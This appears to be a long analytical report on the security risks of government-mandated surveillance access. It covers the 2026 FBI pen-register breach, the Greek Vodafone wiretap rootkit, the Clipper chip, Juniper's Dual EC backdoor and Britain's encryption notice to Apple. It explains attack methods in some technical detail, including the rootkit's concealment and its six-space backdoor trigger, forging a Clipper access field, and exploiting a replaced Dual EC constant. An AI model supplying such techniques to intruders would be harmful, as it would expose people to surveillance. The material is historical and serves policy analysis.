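The Wall Street Journal reported that investigators suspected China, and Politico's sources agreed. Fox News, also citing unnamed sources, reported that China was responsible. The notices to Congress did not identify the attacker, and Nextgov/FCW wrote that it had not independently confirmed a definitive link.

HSToday added that investigators had focused on Salt Typhoon, without saying how it knew. The group would be an obvious suspect because it had already broken into carriers and looked for information about surveillance targets. But several Chinese groups attack federal networks, and getting in through a telecommunications supplier is too common a method to show which one was responsible.

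Later disclosures have not established who was behind the February breach of the FBI's surveillance system. In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI exposed QTFY, a Chinese state-funded group that had worked through a front company in Nanjing and had broken into networks, including the Justice Department's, since 2018. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) reported no link between QTFY and the surveillance system. In November, the Associated Press article *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (Tucker, 2026) repeated the FBI's March description of the February breach and did not name a culprit. China is the leading suspect, according to unnamed officials.

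### What phone numbers reveal

A phone number does not necessarily identify its user, but a foreign intelligence service could search the FBI's records for its own people's numbers, as it could with a carrier's list of wiretap targets. Pen register returns would give it more than such a list, because they also show what the FBI has learned. If the service found one of its officers among the targets, with a month of that officer's calls, it would know which of the officer's contacts the FBI could see. It could then drop an informant whose number appeared in the records and keep using one whom the officer had met only in person. Criminal groups could use such records in the same way.

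Pen registers also reach people whom wiretaps do not. To get one, investigators need only certify that the numbers are relevant to an investigation, while a wiretap requires probable cause. Singel cited leaked figures showing that judges signed 4,886 pen register orders in 1998. Federal and state criminal wiretaps totaled 1,839 in 2006. Investigators can get a pen register before they have enough evidence for a wiretap, so a leak may warn a suspect early enough in a case to destroy evidence or leave the country.

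The carriers lost far more data in 2024, including some conversations, which a pen register system does not contain. But nearly everyone in a carrier's call records is of no interest to a spy, so Salt Typhoon had to work out which phones were worth following. Every number in the FBI's records was one investigators had chosen or one that had been in contact with a number they had chosen, so those records did not need the same sorting.

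The FBI's system may also have covered more companies, because the FBI collects returns from all the carriers it deals with. A breach at a carrier can expose only the orders that carrier received. In 2002 DCSNet already connected to more than 350 switches. A spy service that wanted to know whom the FBI was watching might therefore learn more from one break-in at the bureau than from several at carriers.

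If China was responsible, it is less clear how much it learned about its own agents. The breached system was unclassified, and in 2007 the FBI used a separate classified program for wiretaps on suspected spies. If the FBI still keeps those wiretaps separate, the stolen data may not have included the most sensitive targets. It could still have included a Chinese operative under investigation for an ordinary crime, such as smuggling.

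### Later intrusions at the FBI

In September 2026 the criminal gang ShinyHunters broke into the FBI's job site and claimed to have stolen 2 terabytes of data, including personal information about thousands of employees and applicants. The stolen data revealed some employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance, according to *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). The gang never published the data, but *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026) reported that former officials feared it would sell the data or use it against agents in the field. A foreign intelligence service that already knew from the February data whom the FBI was watching could use such a sale to identify the employees involved in the surveillance. Police later arrested several people over the theft.

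On November 20, CNN reported an apparent breach of the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the database that police across the country use to check for warrants, stolen cars and missing people. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) dates the attack to November 19. The first reports did not establish whether the hackers had copied anything.

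Intruders could also have done harm by changing records. A former FBI official raised this danger in Stevenson's *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (2026), because officers rely on the database during encounters with the public. At a traffic stop, an officer could arrest someone over a false warrant or release a fugitive whose warrant had been deleted. FBI rules offer some protection against false warrants, since an officer must confirm a record with the agency that entered it before acting on it, but they don't protect against deletions.

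By early December, US officials believed that hackers tied to China were probably behind several recent breaches of government networks, including a system used by the CIA. Some officials and experts thought the same hackers had probably hit NCIC too, according to The Next Web's *China-linked hackers used AI tool Artex to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Artex, which a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 as a tool for defenders, uses AI agents to automate attack steps that once needed a person. It mostly tries known flaws that the target has not fixed, much as Salt Typhoon did with the carriers' routers. Officials said AI had probably let the hackers carry out several break-ins in quick succession, which leaves an agency less time to install a security update. The extent of the damage was still unclear.

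None of these later break-ins involved an access point that the law had required a company to build. The FBI gathered the employee data itself, and police agencies put the records into NCIC. The break-ins are evidence of how well the government protects sensitive data, and its record is poor well beyond the FBI. In August 2026, ransomware hit a system at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives that also held information about targets of investigations. Sabin cited federal auditors' finding that 13 of 24 major agencies had reported significant weaknesses in their information-system controls.

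### The end a company cannot secure

The February breach is relevant to mandated access because such access produced the stolen data. The FBI used pen registers long before CALEA and would have kept such records without that law, but it built up DCSNet to receive the call data that CALEA requires carriers to deliver. Any arrangement of this kind involves at least a company and an agency, and often a contractor between them, so an intruder who wants the data can target whichever has the weakest security.

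A carrier that followed all the security advice the government issued after Salt Typhoon would still not protect the records it had already handed over. It cannot inspect the FBI's computers, and it may not refuse a valid order because it doubts their security. The FCC's short-lived security ruling covered only carriers. FISMA covers the agencies, but it was in force throughout, and the visible results in this case were notices to Congress and a Justice Department working group on cyber resilience. The same problem would arise wherever companies must send confidential information to a government office, including reports about AI incidents.

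The FBI can limit the damage from a break-in by keeping less data where an intruder can reach it. Agents need recent returns while they work on a case, but the FBI could move returns from closed cases to storage with no network connection and delete those it no longer needs. Deletion would remove some old call records that might have helped in new investigations. The FBI would also have to delete every copy, including those in the database that analysts search for links.

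## The tapping of the Greek government's phones, 2004 to 2005

Twenty years before Salt Typhoon's breach, intruders in Athens started wiretaps of their own, which Salt Typhoon is not known to have done. They switched on wiretapping software already in the equipment of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier, and listened in on more than 100 mobile phones from about August 2004 to March 2005. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior navy staff, journalists, peace activists and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy.

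Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from *The Athens Affair*, an article by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in July 2007. The article reconstructs the break-in from testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee, technical documents and interviews.

### A wiretap function without its controls

Vodafone ran its network on AXE switches from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. Tapping a phone on an AXE switch normally takes two pieces of software. The remote-control equipment subsystem (RES) runs inside the switch and copies the target's calls. The interception management system (IMS), which Ericsson sold as an optional extra, is the program the carrier's staff use to enter court orders.

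The IMS lists the taps that staff have requested, and RES lists the taps that are running. Every running tap should have a matching request, so an auditor who finds one without a request has good reason to suspect it is illegal.

Vodafone received RES in a general software upgrade, in early 2003 according to Prevelakis and Spinellis, or a year earlier according to The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015). It had not bought the IMS or the digital key that activates the tapping function. It had little reason to buy them, because Greece had no legal procedure for taps of this kind until a presidential decree took effect on March 10, 2005. The United States had pressed for such a procedure before the 2004 Olympics, according to an investigation by the Athens newspaper Kathimerini, carried by Neos Kosmos. The Greek government discussed the idea with the three mobile carriers in December 2003,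 but elections the following March delayed the decree.

Vodafone's switches received the tapping function through the Ericsson upgrade, not because Greek law required it. Ericsson supplied carriers around the world, many of which had to be able to tap their customers. A legal duty in some countries can therefore leave a dormant wiretap function in the networks of another, where the carrier has no use for it and may assign nobody to watch it.

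### The hidden program

The intruders installed their program in three of Vodafone's exchanges between August 4 and 10, 2004, just before the Olympics opened on August 13. A phone switch has to run for years without stopping, so Ericsson designed the AXE to let engineers change its software while it handles calls. That software consisted of about 1,760 blocks, each with spare space for corrections. To patch a block, an engineer replaces one instruction with a jump to new code in the spare space. The intruders altered 29 blocks this way, and their code started taps through RES directly, without the IMS. Vodafone Greece's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, told investigators that the program worked whether or not anyone had activated the lawful interception system.

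When a target was on the phone, the switch sent a copy of the conversation to one of 14 prepaid "shadow" phones, where the intruders could listen or record it. It also sent the shadow phones text messages with the target's location and other details of the call. Mobile phones encrypt calls only over the radio link to the nearest base station, so the switch handled the conversations unencrypted. Investigators found no recordings, and nobody has established how many calls the intruders heard.

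The intruders put much of their work into concealment. They stored the tapped numbers in a separate area of the switch's memory, not in its official register of taps, and changed the command that lists active blocks so that it left theirs out. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders also tampered with the checksums, the codes technicians use to verify that nobody has altered a block. The intruders added a back door for later access. If someone with administrator status typed a harmless command followed by six spaces, the switch stopped logging, suppressed the alarm that should have reported that logging had stopped, and accepted wiretap commands.

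Security experts call software that hides itself in this way a rootkit. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier rootkit on a special-purpose machine such as a phone switch. This one was about 6,500 lines of code in PLEX, a language that few people outside Ericsson and its contractors had reason to learn.

### The update that failed

On January 24, 2005, the intruders made a mistake while updating their software at a fourth exchange. Text messages from another carrier's customers stopped getting through, and the switch generated an automatic failure report. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause.

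Ericsson's engineers first examined the dumps, the copies of all its programs and data that a switch makes at regular intervals. They found two areas of memory full of phone numbers, and then the hidden program. They had only its machine code, from which they painstakingly reconstructed an approximation of the intruders' source code. Investigators used older dumps to work out how long the taps had run, which numbers they covered, and who had called whom, when, and for how long.

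Ericsson told Vodafone about the program on March 4, seven months after the intruders installed it. Vodafone had already erased one copy by accident on February 11, when it moved one exchange to a newer release of Ericsson's software.

### The evidence Vodafone lost

Vodafone's technicians isolated the program on March 7. Koronias ordered its removal the next day and informed the government on March 10. He later said that "the company had to react immediately," which is understandable given that the prime minister's phone was being tapped. But the police could have located the shadow phones only while they were switched on, and the head of the Greek intelligence service told investigators that the removal "meant our hands were tied." Vodafone could instead have gone to the authorities first, so that they could warn the targets privately and trace the phones while the program was still running.

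Prevelakis and Spinellis think the deactivation almost certainly alerted the intruders. Their timeline leaves room for doubt, because the shadow phones made no calls after March 4, the day of Ericsson's warning. The phones may have stayed on to receive copied conversations, or someone may have warned the intruders before Vodafone deactivated the program.

Vodafone lost other records through routine operations. The switches kept their transaction logs for only five days, because Vodafone wanted the storage space for billing data. In July 2005, during the investigation, the company upgraded two of the three servers through which its staff reached the switches. The upgrade wiped the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy. Vodafone also destroyed an exchange's visitor books after their six-month retention period. Those books covered the day of the failed update,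 when, according to a state report, the last person to access the exchange had been issued a visitor's badge.

In December 2006 the Greek communications privacy authority, ADAE, fined Vodafone €76 million for failing to protect its network. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* put the number of targets at 106. Leyden's *Vodafone fined €76m over Greek wiretap scandal* reports that Vodafone called the penalty "illegal, unfair and totally groundless" and said the inquiry was incomplete because officials had not yet questioned Ericsson. Prevelakis and Spinellis criticized Vodafone's handling of the evidence, but thought investigators had lost the companies' goodwill by accusing Vodafone and Ericsson. They warned that scapegoating the operator encourages other companies to hide break-ins.

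### Who was responsible

Insiders were the first suspects. ADAE concluded in 2006 that help from people inside Vodafone had been "absolutely necessary" at some stages, according to Neos Kosmos. The necessary skills were available in Athens, where Intracom Telecom had done much of Ericsson's AXE programming for 15 years, and one of the exchanges stood on Intracom's main campus. But Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of an inside job and thought the intruders could have worked remotely.

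Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning, died on March 9, 2005, the day after Koronias ordered the program's removal. Greek prosecutors treated his death as a suicide but considered it causally linked to the wiretapping. In *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had not investigated the death adequately and that suicide was only one possible explanation. A third Greek inquiry began that November. The Press Project reported its outcome in *Tsalikidis' doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder*, but did not explain the grounds. Nobody has established that Tsalikidis took part in the tapping or discovered it.

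The evidence pointing to the United States comes mainly from the shadow phones. Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015) reports that someone bought four phones at a shop in Piraeus, the port of Athens, in June 2004, and that three of them became shadow phones. Investigators connected the purchase to the US embassy through a SIM card. The Intercept reported that a card from one of the four phones had later been in a phone registered to the embassy, while Neos Kosmos described an embassy card in one of the four phones. Either version would tie the purchase to the embassy.

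In February 2015 a Greek magistrate issued an arrest warrant on espionage charges for William Basil, a CIA officer who had worked at the embassy under diplomatic cover. The shop's manager had identified a member of Basil's family as the buyer. Basil had offered through a lawyer to answer questions, but dropped the idea after leaks to the press. In October 2016 a prosecutor proposed trying him for spying, according to Statewatch's *Prosecutor wants US suspect to face trial for wiretapping*. Nobody has reported a verdict.

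A former senior US intelligence official, speaking anonymously, told The Intercept that the National Security Agency (NSA) had installed the taps with the Greek government's approval, to watch for terrorists during the Olympics. The official said the agency had promised to remove them afterward but switched them back on without telling the Greeks. The CIA and NSA declined to comment. A former member of the Karamanlis government told Kathimerini that the story of Greek approval "makes sense," but did not confirm it.

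Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, give the account some support. One records that NSA hackers carried out operations "against Greek communications providers" to prepare for the Games, though The Intercept quoted nothing from it that names Vodafone or describes the hidden program. Another, a 2012 presentation titled "Exploiting Foreign Lawful Intercept Roundtable," listed Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt among the countries of interest. At least one major intelligence agency, then, has regularly attacked other countries' wiretap systems. American involvement is the best-supported explanation of the Greek case, but the phones are evidence only of who received the calls, not of who wrote the program or got it into the switches.

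### What the built-in function contributed

Blaze wrote in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007) that the case definitively confirmed critics' old warning about built-in wiretapping, and he complained that intercept interfaces get little technical scrutiny. In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), Steven Bellovin, the Columbia computer scientist who had criticized the FBI's collection network, concluded that built-in wiretap facilities are risky and that logs are important, including those kept for reasons other than security.

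The critics' argument is stronger here than in the Salt Typhoon case, because the intruders used the intercept function itself to collect conversations. Ericsson had already written and tested the code that picks out one customer's calls and copies them. The intruders only had to turn it on, direct the copies to their own phones, and hide what they were doing.

But RES did not let the intruders into the network, and it would have been of little use to an ordinary hacker. They also needed enough access to patch the switches and a rare knowledge of how AXE software works. People with both could probably have copied calls without RES, by adapting the switch's conference-call function. They would have had to write more code, however, which would have increased the risk of the kind of error that eventually exposed them. RES made the operation much easier, and perhaps made it practical to run for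 seven months.

### Whether the missing audit software would have caught them

The Intercept probably overstated the case when it called the absence of the IMS "the technical opening" the intruders needed. An audit compares the requests in the IMS with the taps the switch reports, and the intruders had kept their taps out of the switch's register. Even if Vodafone had owned the IMS, an auditor might have found that the two lists matched while more than 100 illegal taps were running.

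The IMS would have been more useful against a less skilled intruder, such as an employee who used RES without a court order and left the tap in the register. It might also have helped indirectly, because a carrier that has bought a wiretap system has to make somebody responsible for it, and that person has a reason to ask what RES is doing. Vodafone officially had no taps, so nobody there had a list of them to check.

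To catch intruders who control its switch, a carrier needs evidence that they cannot alter from inside it. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommended a separate monitoring computer running its own software. They also suggested a statistical analysis of call records, which might have revealed that calls to the shadow phones coincided with calls on the tapped ones. Ericsson found the program by studying dumps away from the switch, and such dumps had contained the evidence long before the text messages failed.

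A simpler remedy for a dormant function is to leave it out. If Ericsson had been able to supply the upgrade without RES to customers who had not bought the interception package, the Greek police would have lost nothing, because they had no legal procedure for using it until the decree of March 2005. Vodafone ordered the full interception software that October, and Ericsson delivered it on November 18.

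## Government access to encrypted products: the Clipper chip, Juniper and Apple

End-to-end encryption would have left the intruders in Athens with little beyond their targets' phone numbers and locations. It defeats court-ordered wiretaps in the same way, because the carrier has no decryption key. So since the early 1990s, governments have pressed the makers of encrypted products to keep a means of access. Computer scientists developed most of the general argument against mandated access points in response to these demands, long before Salt Typhoon.

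### The Clipper chip and its spare key

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone else who had one. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. As Blaze described in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement for its encryption, and AT&T agreed to adopt it and recalled the original model. In return the government promised to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, at more than $1,000 each. No other company released a full product based on the design.

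The government announced that design, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. Americans could already use any encryption they liked, but the law classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department license to export them. Products containing Clipper would be free of that restriction. Adopting Clipper was voluntary, unlike complying with CALEA, but a company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad had few other options.

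Clipper relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of the key that unlocks encrypted data. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent secret key, called the unit key. Two government agencies would each hold one share of a copy of the unit key. The shares had to be combined bit by bit to recover the key, and one share alone was no more useful than a random number.

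For each call, the two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key and used it to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also sent a 128-bit law enforcement access field (LEAF) containing the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits). A checksum is a short code calculated from other data so that a receiver can detect errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole LEAF with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. A receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had accepted the LEAF.

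Agents with a wiretap order would record the call and its LEAF, then use the family key to read the serial number. They would take that number to the two agencies, combine the agencies' shares into the unit key, and use it to decrypt the session key, which would decrypt the call.

The designers had clearly thought about theft, since a hacker or corrupt official at one agency would have got nothing useful. But the unit key never changed, so agents who had it could decrypt any recording of the device's past or future calls. A judge could limit an order to 30 days, but after that only the agents' own procedures would have kept them from using the key again.

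### How to forge an access field

The NSA gave Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, a plug-in card containing a later version of the chip, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. Blaze wanted to know how the chip forced people to send a genuine LEAF.

The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify the encrypted session key in the LEAF. It could only test the checksum, which depended on the current session key and on a random value that changed with each session. With this test, the chip rejected obvious tricks, such as when Blaze flipped a single bit anywhere in a LEAF or reused one from an earlier session key.

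But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string passes the test about once in 65,536 tries. To evade the government, a user could feed random strings to their own chip until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real LEAF. The other person's chip would accept it and decrypt the conversation normally. Agents who opened the fake LEAF would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

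The search takes 65,536 tries on average, and the chance of success passes one half after about 45,000. In the 1994 paper that announced the flaw, Blaze reported that each try took about 38 milliseconds on the NSA's card, so an average search would take about 42 minutes. That is too long to wait before a phone call but tolerable for an email or a stored file, and someone with several cards could divide the work. Guessing the 80-bit session key would have taken up to 2^80 tries, which is 2^64 times the average for this search.

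A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search time on one card to about five years. But the serial number, encrypted session key and checksum already filled the package's 128 bits, so the designers would have had to lengthen the package or shorten another field.

NIST (1994), the agency that had issued the escrow standard, replied that the technology still met its basic goal of giving users very secure communications while leaving lawful wiretaps possible. It added that private use was strictly voluntary. NIST had a point, because a criminal did not need Blaze's method to escape Clipper and could encrypt a message with other software first. But that also means Clipper would mostly have caught people who made no effort to avoid it.

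The flaw in Clipper is evidence that such systems are hard to design, because the NSA, which employed some of the best cryptographers in the world, made the mistake in a part that looked simple. It is not evidence that intruders take over access points, since a forged LEAF hurt the police but did not let a stranger listen to anyone's calls. Frankel and Yung later carried out further attacks on Clipper and several rival escrow designs in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

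Blaze doubts that Clipper would have survived even with a sound LEAF. The key database would have become a very attractive target, and the scheme required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. The government tried again under the name "key recovery," then gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules. In 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia cited Clipper's failure as a warning when it argued against remote controls in AI chips.

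### The changed constant in Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorized code in its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and government agencies used to encrypt traffic between their offices. One change let anyone who knew a certain password log in as an administrator. The other exploited a weakness that many cryptographers believed the NSA had designed, and let an eavesdropper decrypt the traffic.

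Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't predict. Juniper's firewalls produced theirs with Dual EC, a generator from the NSA that NIST made a standard in 2006. Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but working backward from the result to the number is infeasible. At each step, the generator holds a secret number s, outputs most of one coordinate of the point sQ, and takes its next secret number from the point sP.

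Whoever chooses the two points can choose them so that P = dQ, and keep the number d secret. That person can take the output point sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

An eavesdropper can use the result to work out the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 candidates, which takes a modern computer very little time.

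Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. The NSA never showed that it had chosen the standard's points innocently, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the agency knew d, though nobody has publicly proved that it did. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

Juniper had used its own Q and said that it passed the output through a second generator, which would have hidden what the eavesdropper needed. But *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) found that a programming error made the software skip the second generator. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q, presumably with one for which the intruder knew d. The replacement stayed in the product for three years. Bloomberg News reported in 2021 that Juniper had added Dual EC because the Pentagon, a customer,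 wanted it. People involved in the company's investigation told Bloomberg that a Chinese group, APT5, had replaced Juniper's Q.

No law required Juniper to use Dual EC, and no agency acknowledged that it gave anyone access. The case still shows what can happen to a built-in weakness, whoever put it there. An intruder able to alter Juniper's software could have done harm without Dual EC, as the secret password demonstrates. But a reviewer might notice the extra code that checks a password, whereas a replaced constant is hard to spot because both the old and new values look random. If the NSA did hold a key to such generators, the arrangement was secure only as long as nobody else could replace the constant, and an intruder replaced it in Juniper's product.

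### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

In 2015 British Prime Minister David Cameron and FBI Director James Comey called for a way to read encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze and Bellovin, replied that July in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson and colleagues, 2015). No government had published a design for them to examine, so they based their argument on what any design would need.

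"Keys Under Doormats" predicted that access features would make systems more complex, and complexity is a common source of security flaws. Each new feature can interact with the others in ways its designers did not foresee. Surveillance features are also harder to test than ordinary ones, because they have to work without the user noticing and few people may know how they work. The Clipper checksum and Juniper's skipped generator are both errors of this kind, though such errors are also common in ordinary software.

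Built-in access also rules out some of the best protective designs. Many messaging apps use forward secrecy, which means they delete each session key after use, so someone who steals a phone's long-term key cannot decrypt old messages. An app that must keep past messages readable for the police cannot fully do this, because a copy of the key has to survive somewhere. Modern systems often use one key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. A third party with that key could forge messages as well as read them, which would make the messages less reliable as evidence in court.

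Concentrating the keys creates another risk. An intruder who wants a million people's messages normally has to break into a million phones or find a flaw the phones share. If one agency or company holds all the keys, one break-in may be enough. Splitting each key among several holders, as Clipper did, makes theft harder but slows the police, who may need a tap within hours. The faster and more often the holders must combine the pieces, the less protection the split provides.

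The last objection is that many countries can claim jurisdiction over the same phone or app, because companies sell it in most of the world. If a company can decrypt messages for British police, Chinese and Russian police can demand the same service, and the company has no neutral way to decide which governments deserve it. A traveler's phone may also come under several countries' laws in a single week.

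Abelson and colleagues showed that government access has drawbacks, and argued that a government should publish a specification so that outsiders can assess them. They did not show that secure access is impossible, though critics sometimes shorten their argument to that claim. The drawbacks also differ by product. Forward secrecy matters a great deal for messages but hardly applies to a photo archive, which the owner wants to be able to open for years.

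### The secret British order to Apple

The dispute between Apple and the British government concerns data such as photo archives. Apple normally holds the keys to much of what customers store in iCloud, its online storage service, and can give the data to the police when they have a warrant. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves the keys only on the customer's devices. The FBI criticized the move, according to TechTarget.

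On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to ensure it could provide data protected by this setting, anywhere in the world. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that such a notice obliges a company to build and maintain the ability to carry out warrants, but does not itself authorize surveillance. This obligation can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The company may not disclose the notice without the government's permission. It can ask for a review, which involves a technical board and a judicial commissioner, and can then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance.

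Apple responded by withdrawing the setting in Britain. It told customers that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would. New British users lost the option of end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including device backups, photos, notes and files. Apple could not remotely turn the setting off for people who already used it, so it said it would give them time to turn it off themselves, which they would have to do to keep their accounts. Fifteen other kinds of data, such as passwords and health records, stayed end-to-end encrypted, as did iMessage and FaceTime. But an ordinary iCloud backup can contain the key to a customer's stored messages, so losing end-to-end encryption for backups may expose some conversations too.

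The British government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has long used to help the police, according to a statement quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The government added that it never has direct access to a company's systems or data. As far as outsiders can tell, this describes the outcome more fairly than the word "backdoor." British customers are back where every iCloud customer was before December 2022, with Apple holding the keys and its staff answering warrants. That weakness existed before the notice, which appears to have stopped Apple from removing it. An intruder who reached the relevant keys at Apple could now read data in Britain that they could not read in France.

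### American pressure and the tribunal's ruling

The order's reported reach caused a dispute between the US and British governments. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review, while President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China." The Financial Times reported that Britain had sought access to Americans' data. *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* (Martin, 2026) noted that this appears to conflict with a data-sharing agreement under which neither country may intentionally target the other's citizens.

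In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down." On August 19 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. The Home Office issued a new notice in September. The original request had covered British and American customers and the new one applied only to British users, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, which relayed a later Financial Times report.

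This is close to what Abelson and colleagues had predicted, since one government claimed access to a worldwide product and another objected. The United States protected its own citizens, so such conflicts can be settled. But it had unusual influence over the British government and Apple, and few other governments could have won the same exemption.

The order was secret, which made it harder for anyone else to judge. Two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president, the attorney general and their staffs, but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. Outside engineers were worse off because they could not examine a capability the government would not admit existed.

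The tribunal lifted part of that secrecy in April 2025, when it rejected the government's request to hide the fact that Apple was suing. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals then brought their own claim. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances," apparently the replacement of the original notice, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

At a hearing that September, the government still maintained that even confirming the notice would damage national security. It told the tribunal that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" it and that an investigation had found no government source for the press reports. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the government gave no details of that investigation. The government also produced no assessment showing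 that the disclosures of April 2025 had done harm. On November 19, 2026, the three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), ruled against the government and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Keenan and Basri write that no British court or tribunal had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful. Carmichael and colleagues expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, after the parties agreed that the planned date of December 2026 was impractical. Parts of the hearing will be private. Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable to British users who had not turned it on before Apple withdrew it.

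### The evidence that police lose

The FBI points to cases where a judge has found probable cause and approved a search, and the company is willing to hand over the evidence but cannot read it. Records of who contacted whom may be enough to trace a drug network, but in a case of child sexual abuse the images may be both the proof of the crime and the only means of identifying the victim. End-to-end encryption also prevents a company from finding such images on its own servers. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would have searched customers' devices for them, but Martin recounts that it quietly shelved the plan in 2022 after criticism. The British government argues that judges can already authorize searches of a home, a parcel or a car, and that online data should be no different.

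Some cases of this kind undoubtedly occur, but their number is much less certain. The FBI said for months that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted wrongly. The Washington Post put the real number between 1,000 and 2,000. Blaze cited the government's annual wiretap report for 2010, which showed that police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and that it never prevented them from recovering the evidence.

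That figure is too old to settle the matter, because WhatsApp only finished encrypting its users' messages end to end in 2016. It also leaves out taps that the police never requested because they knew they would get nothing readable. A useful count would cover investigations that failed because the evidence was encrypted, but neither the FBI nor its critics have published one.

Blaze thought the police had adapted. A message has to be readable on the recipient's phone or computer, so investigators can hack that device instead of breaking the encryption. Hacking takes work for each target, which makes it poorly suited to mass surveillance. Blaze counted that as an advantage, but the work is a serious obstacle for a local police force with a hundred seized phones and a small budget.

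Another drawback of hacking is that it requires software flaws that the manufacturer has not fixed. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wrote in a 2018 essay for the website Lawfare that this conflicts with demands that governments disclose every flaw they find. The objection is good, but weaker than it looks. Salt Typhoon got into carriers through flaws that had been public for years. Criminals also neglect their updates, so police can sometimes use known flaws against them. They can report a flaw after using it, too, though they then have to find another.

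### A silent participant in the chat

Levy and Robinson also described a form of access that needs no key database. The company behind a messaging app runs the directory that tells each phone which keys belong to which people. They proposed that, on receiving a warrant, the company silently add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant. Messages would still be encrypted from end to end, but the police could read them too. They compared this to the "virtual crocodile clips" of an ordinary phone tap. The comparison is apt because a phone switch does much the same when it adds a silent leg to a call.

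This avoids several of the objections in *Keys Under Doormats*. The app could keep forward secrecy, because the police would receive new messages as they arrived and could not read old ones. There would be no store of keys to steal, and the company would have to act separately for each target. Levy and Robinson accepted that the police could not expect to succeed every time. They also thought the details of any scheme would probably become public, but did not believe this would drive all criminals to other services.

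The extra participant would be hard to hide. Apps normally show who is in a conversation, and many warn users when a contact's keys change, so the company would have to suppress those notices for a suspect. If it built this function into the app that everyone uses, every customer would have software that could hide a listener, much as Vodafone's switches had a wiretap function that the company never used. An intruder or employee who controlled the directory could then join conversations unseen. If the company instead sent a special version of the app only to the suspect, it would be misusing its update system, and people would have reason to distrust updates.

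Defenders of the proposal can answer that whoever controls the directory can already deceive users who never check their contacts' keys, and few people check. But in 2023 WhatsApp and Apple both introduced automatic checks to expose false keys, and a duty to keep silent access possible would presumably forbid them. The proposal would therefore add little danger to an app that lacks such checks, but considerably more to one that has them.

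### The keys that companies already hold

Apple's phones install an update only if Apple has signed it with a secret key. Someone who stole that key and could deliver an update to a phone might install software that copied everything on it. Supporters of lawful access infer that companies can protect an extremely dangerous key when they have to. On that reasoning, Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed in 2018 that phone makers guard a key for unlocking seized phones as carefully as they guard their signing keys.

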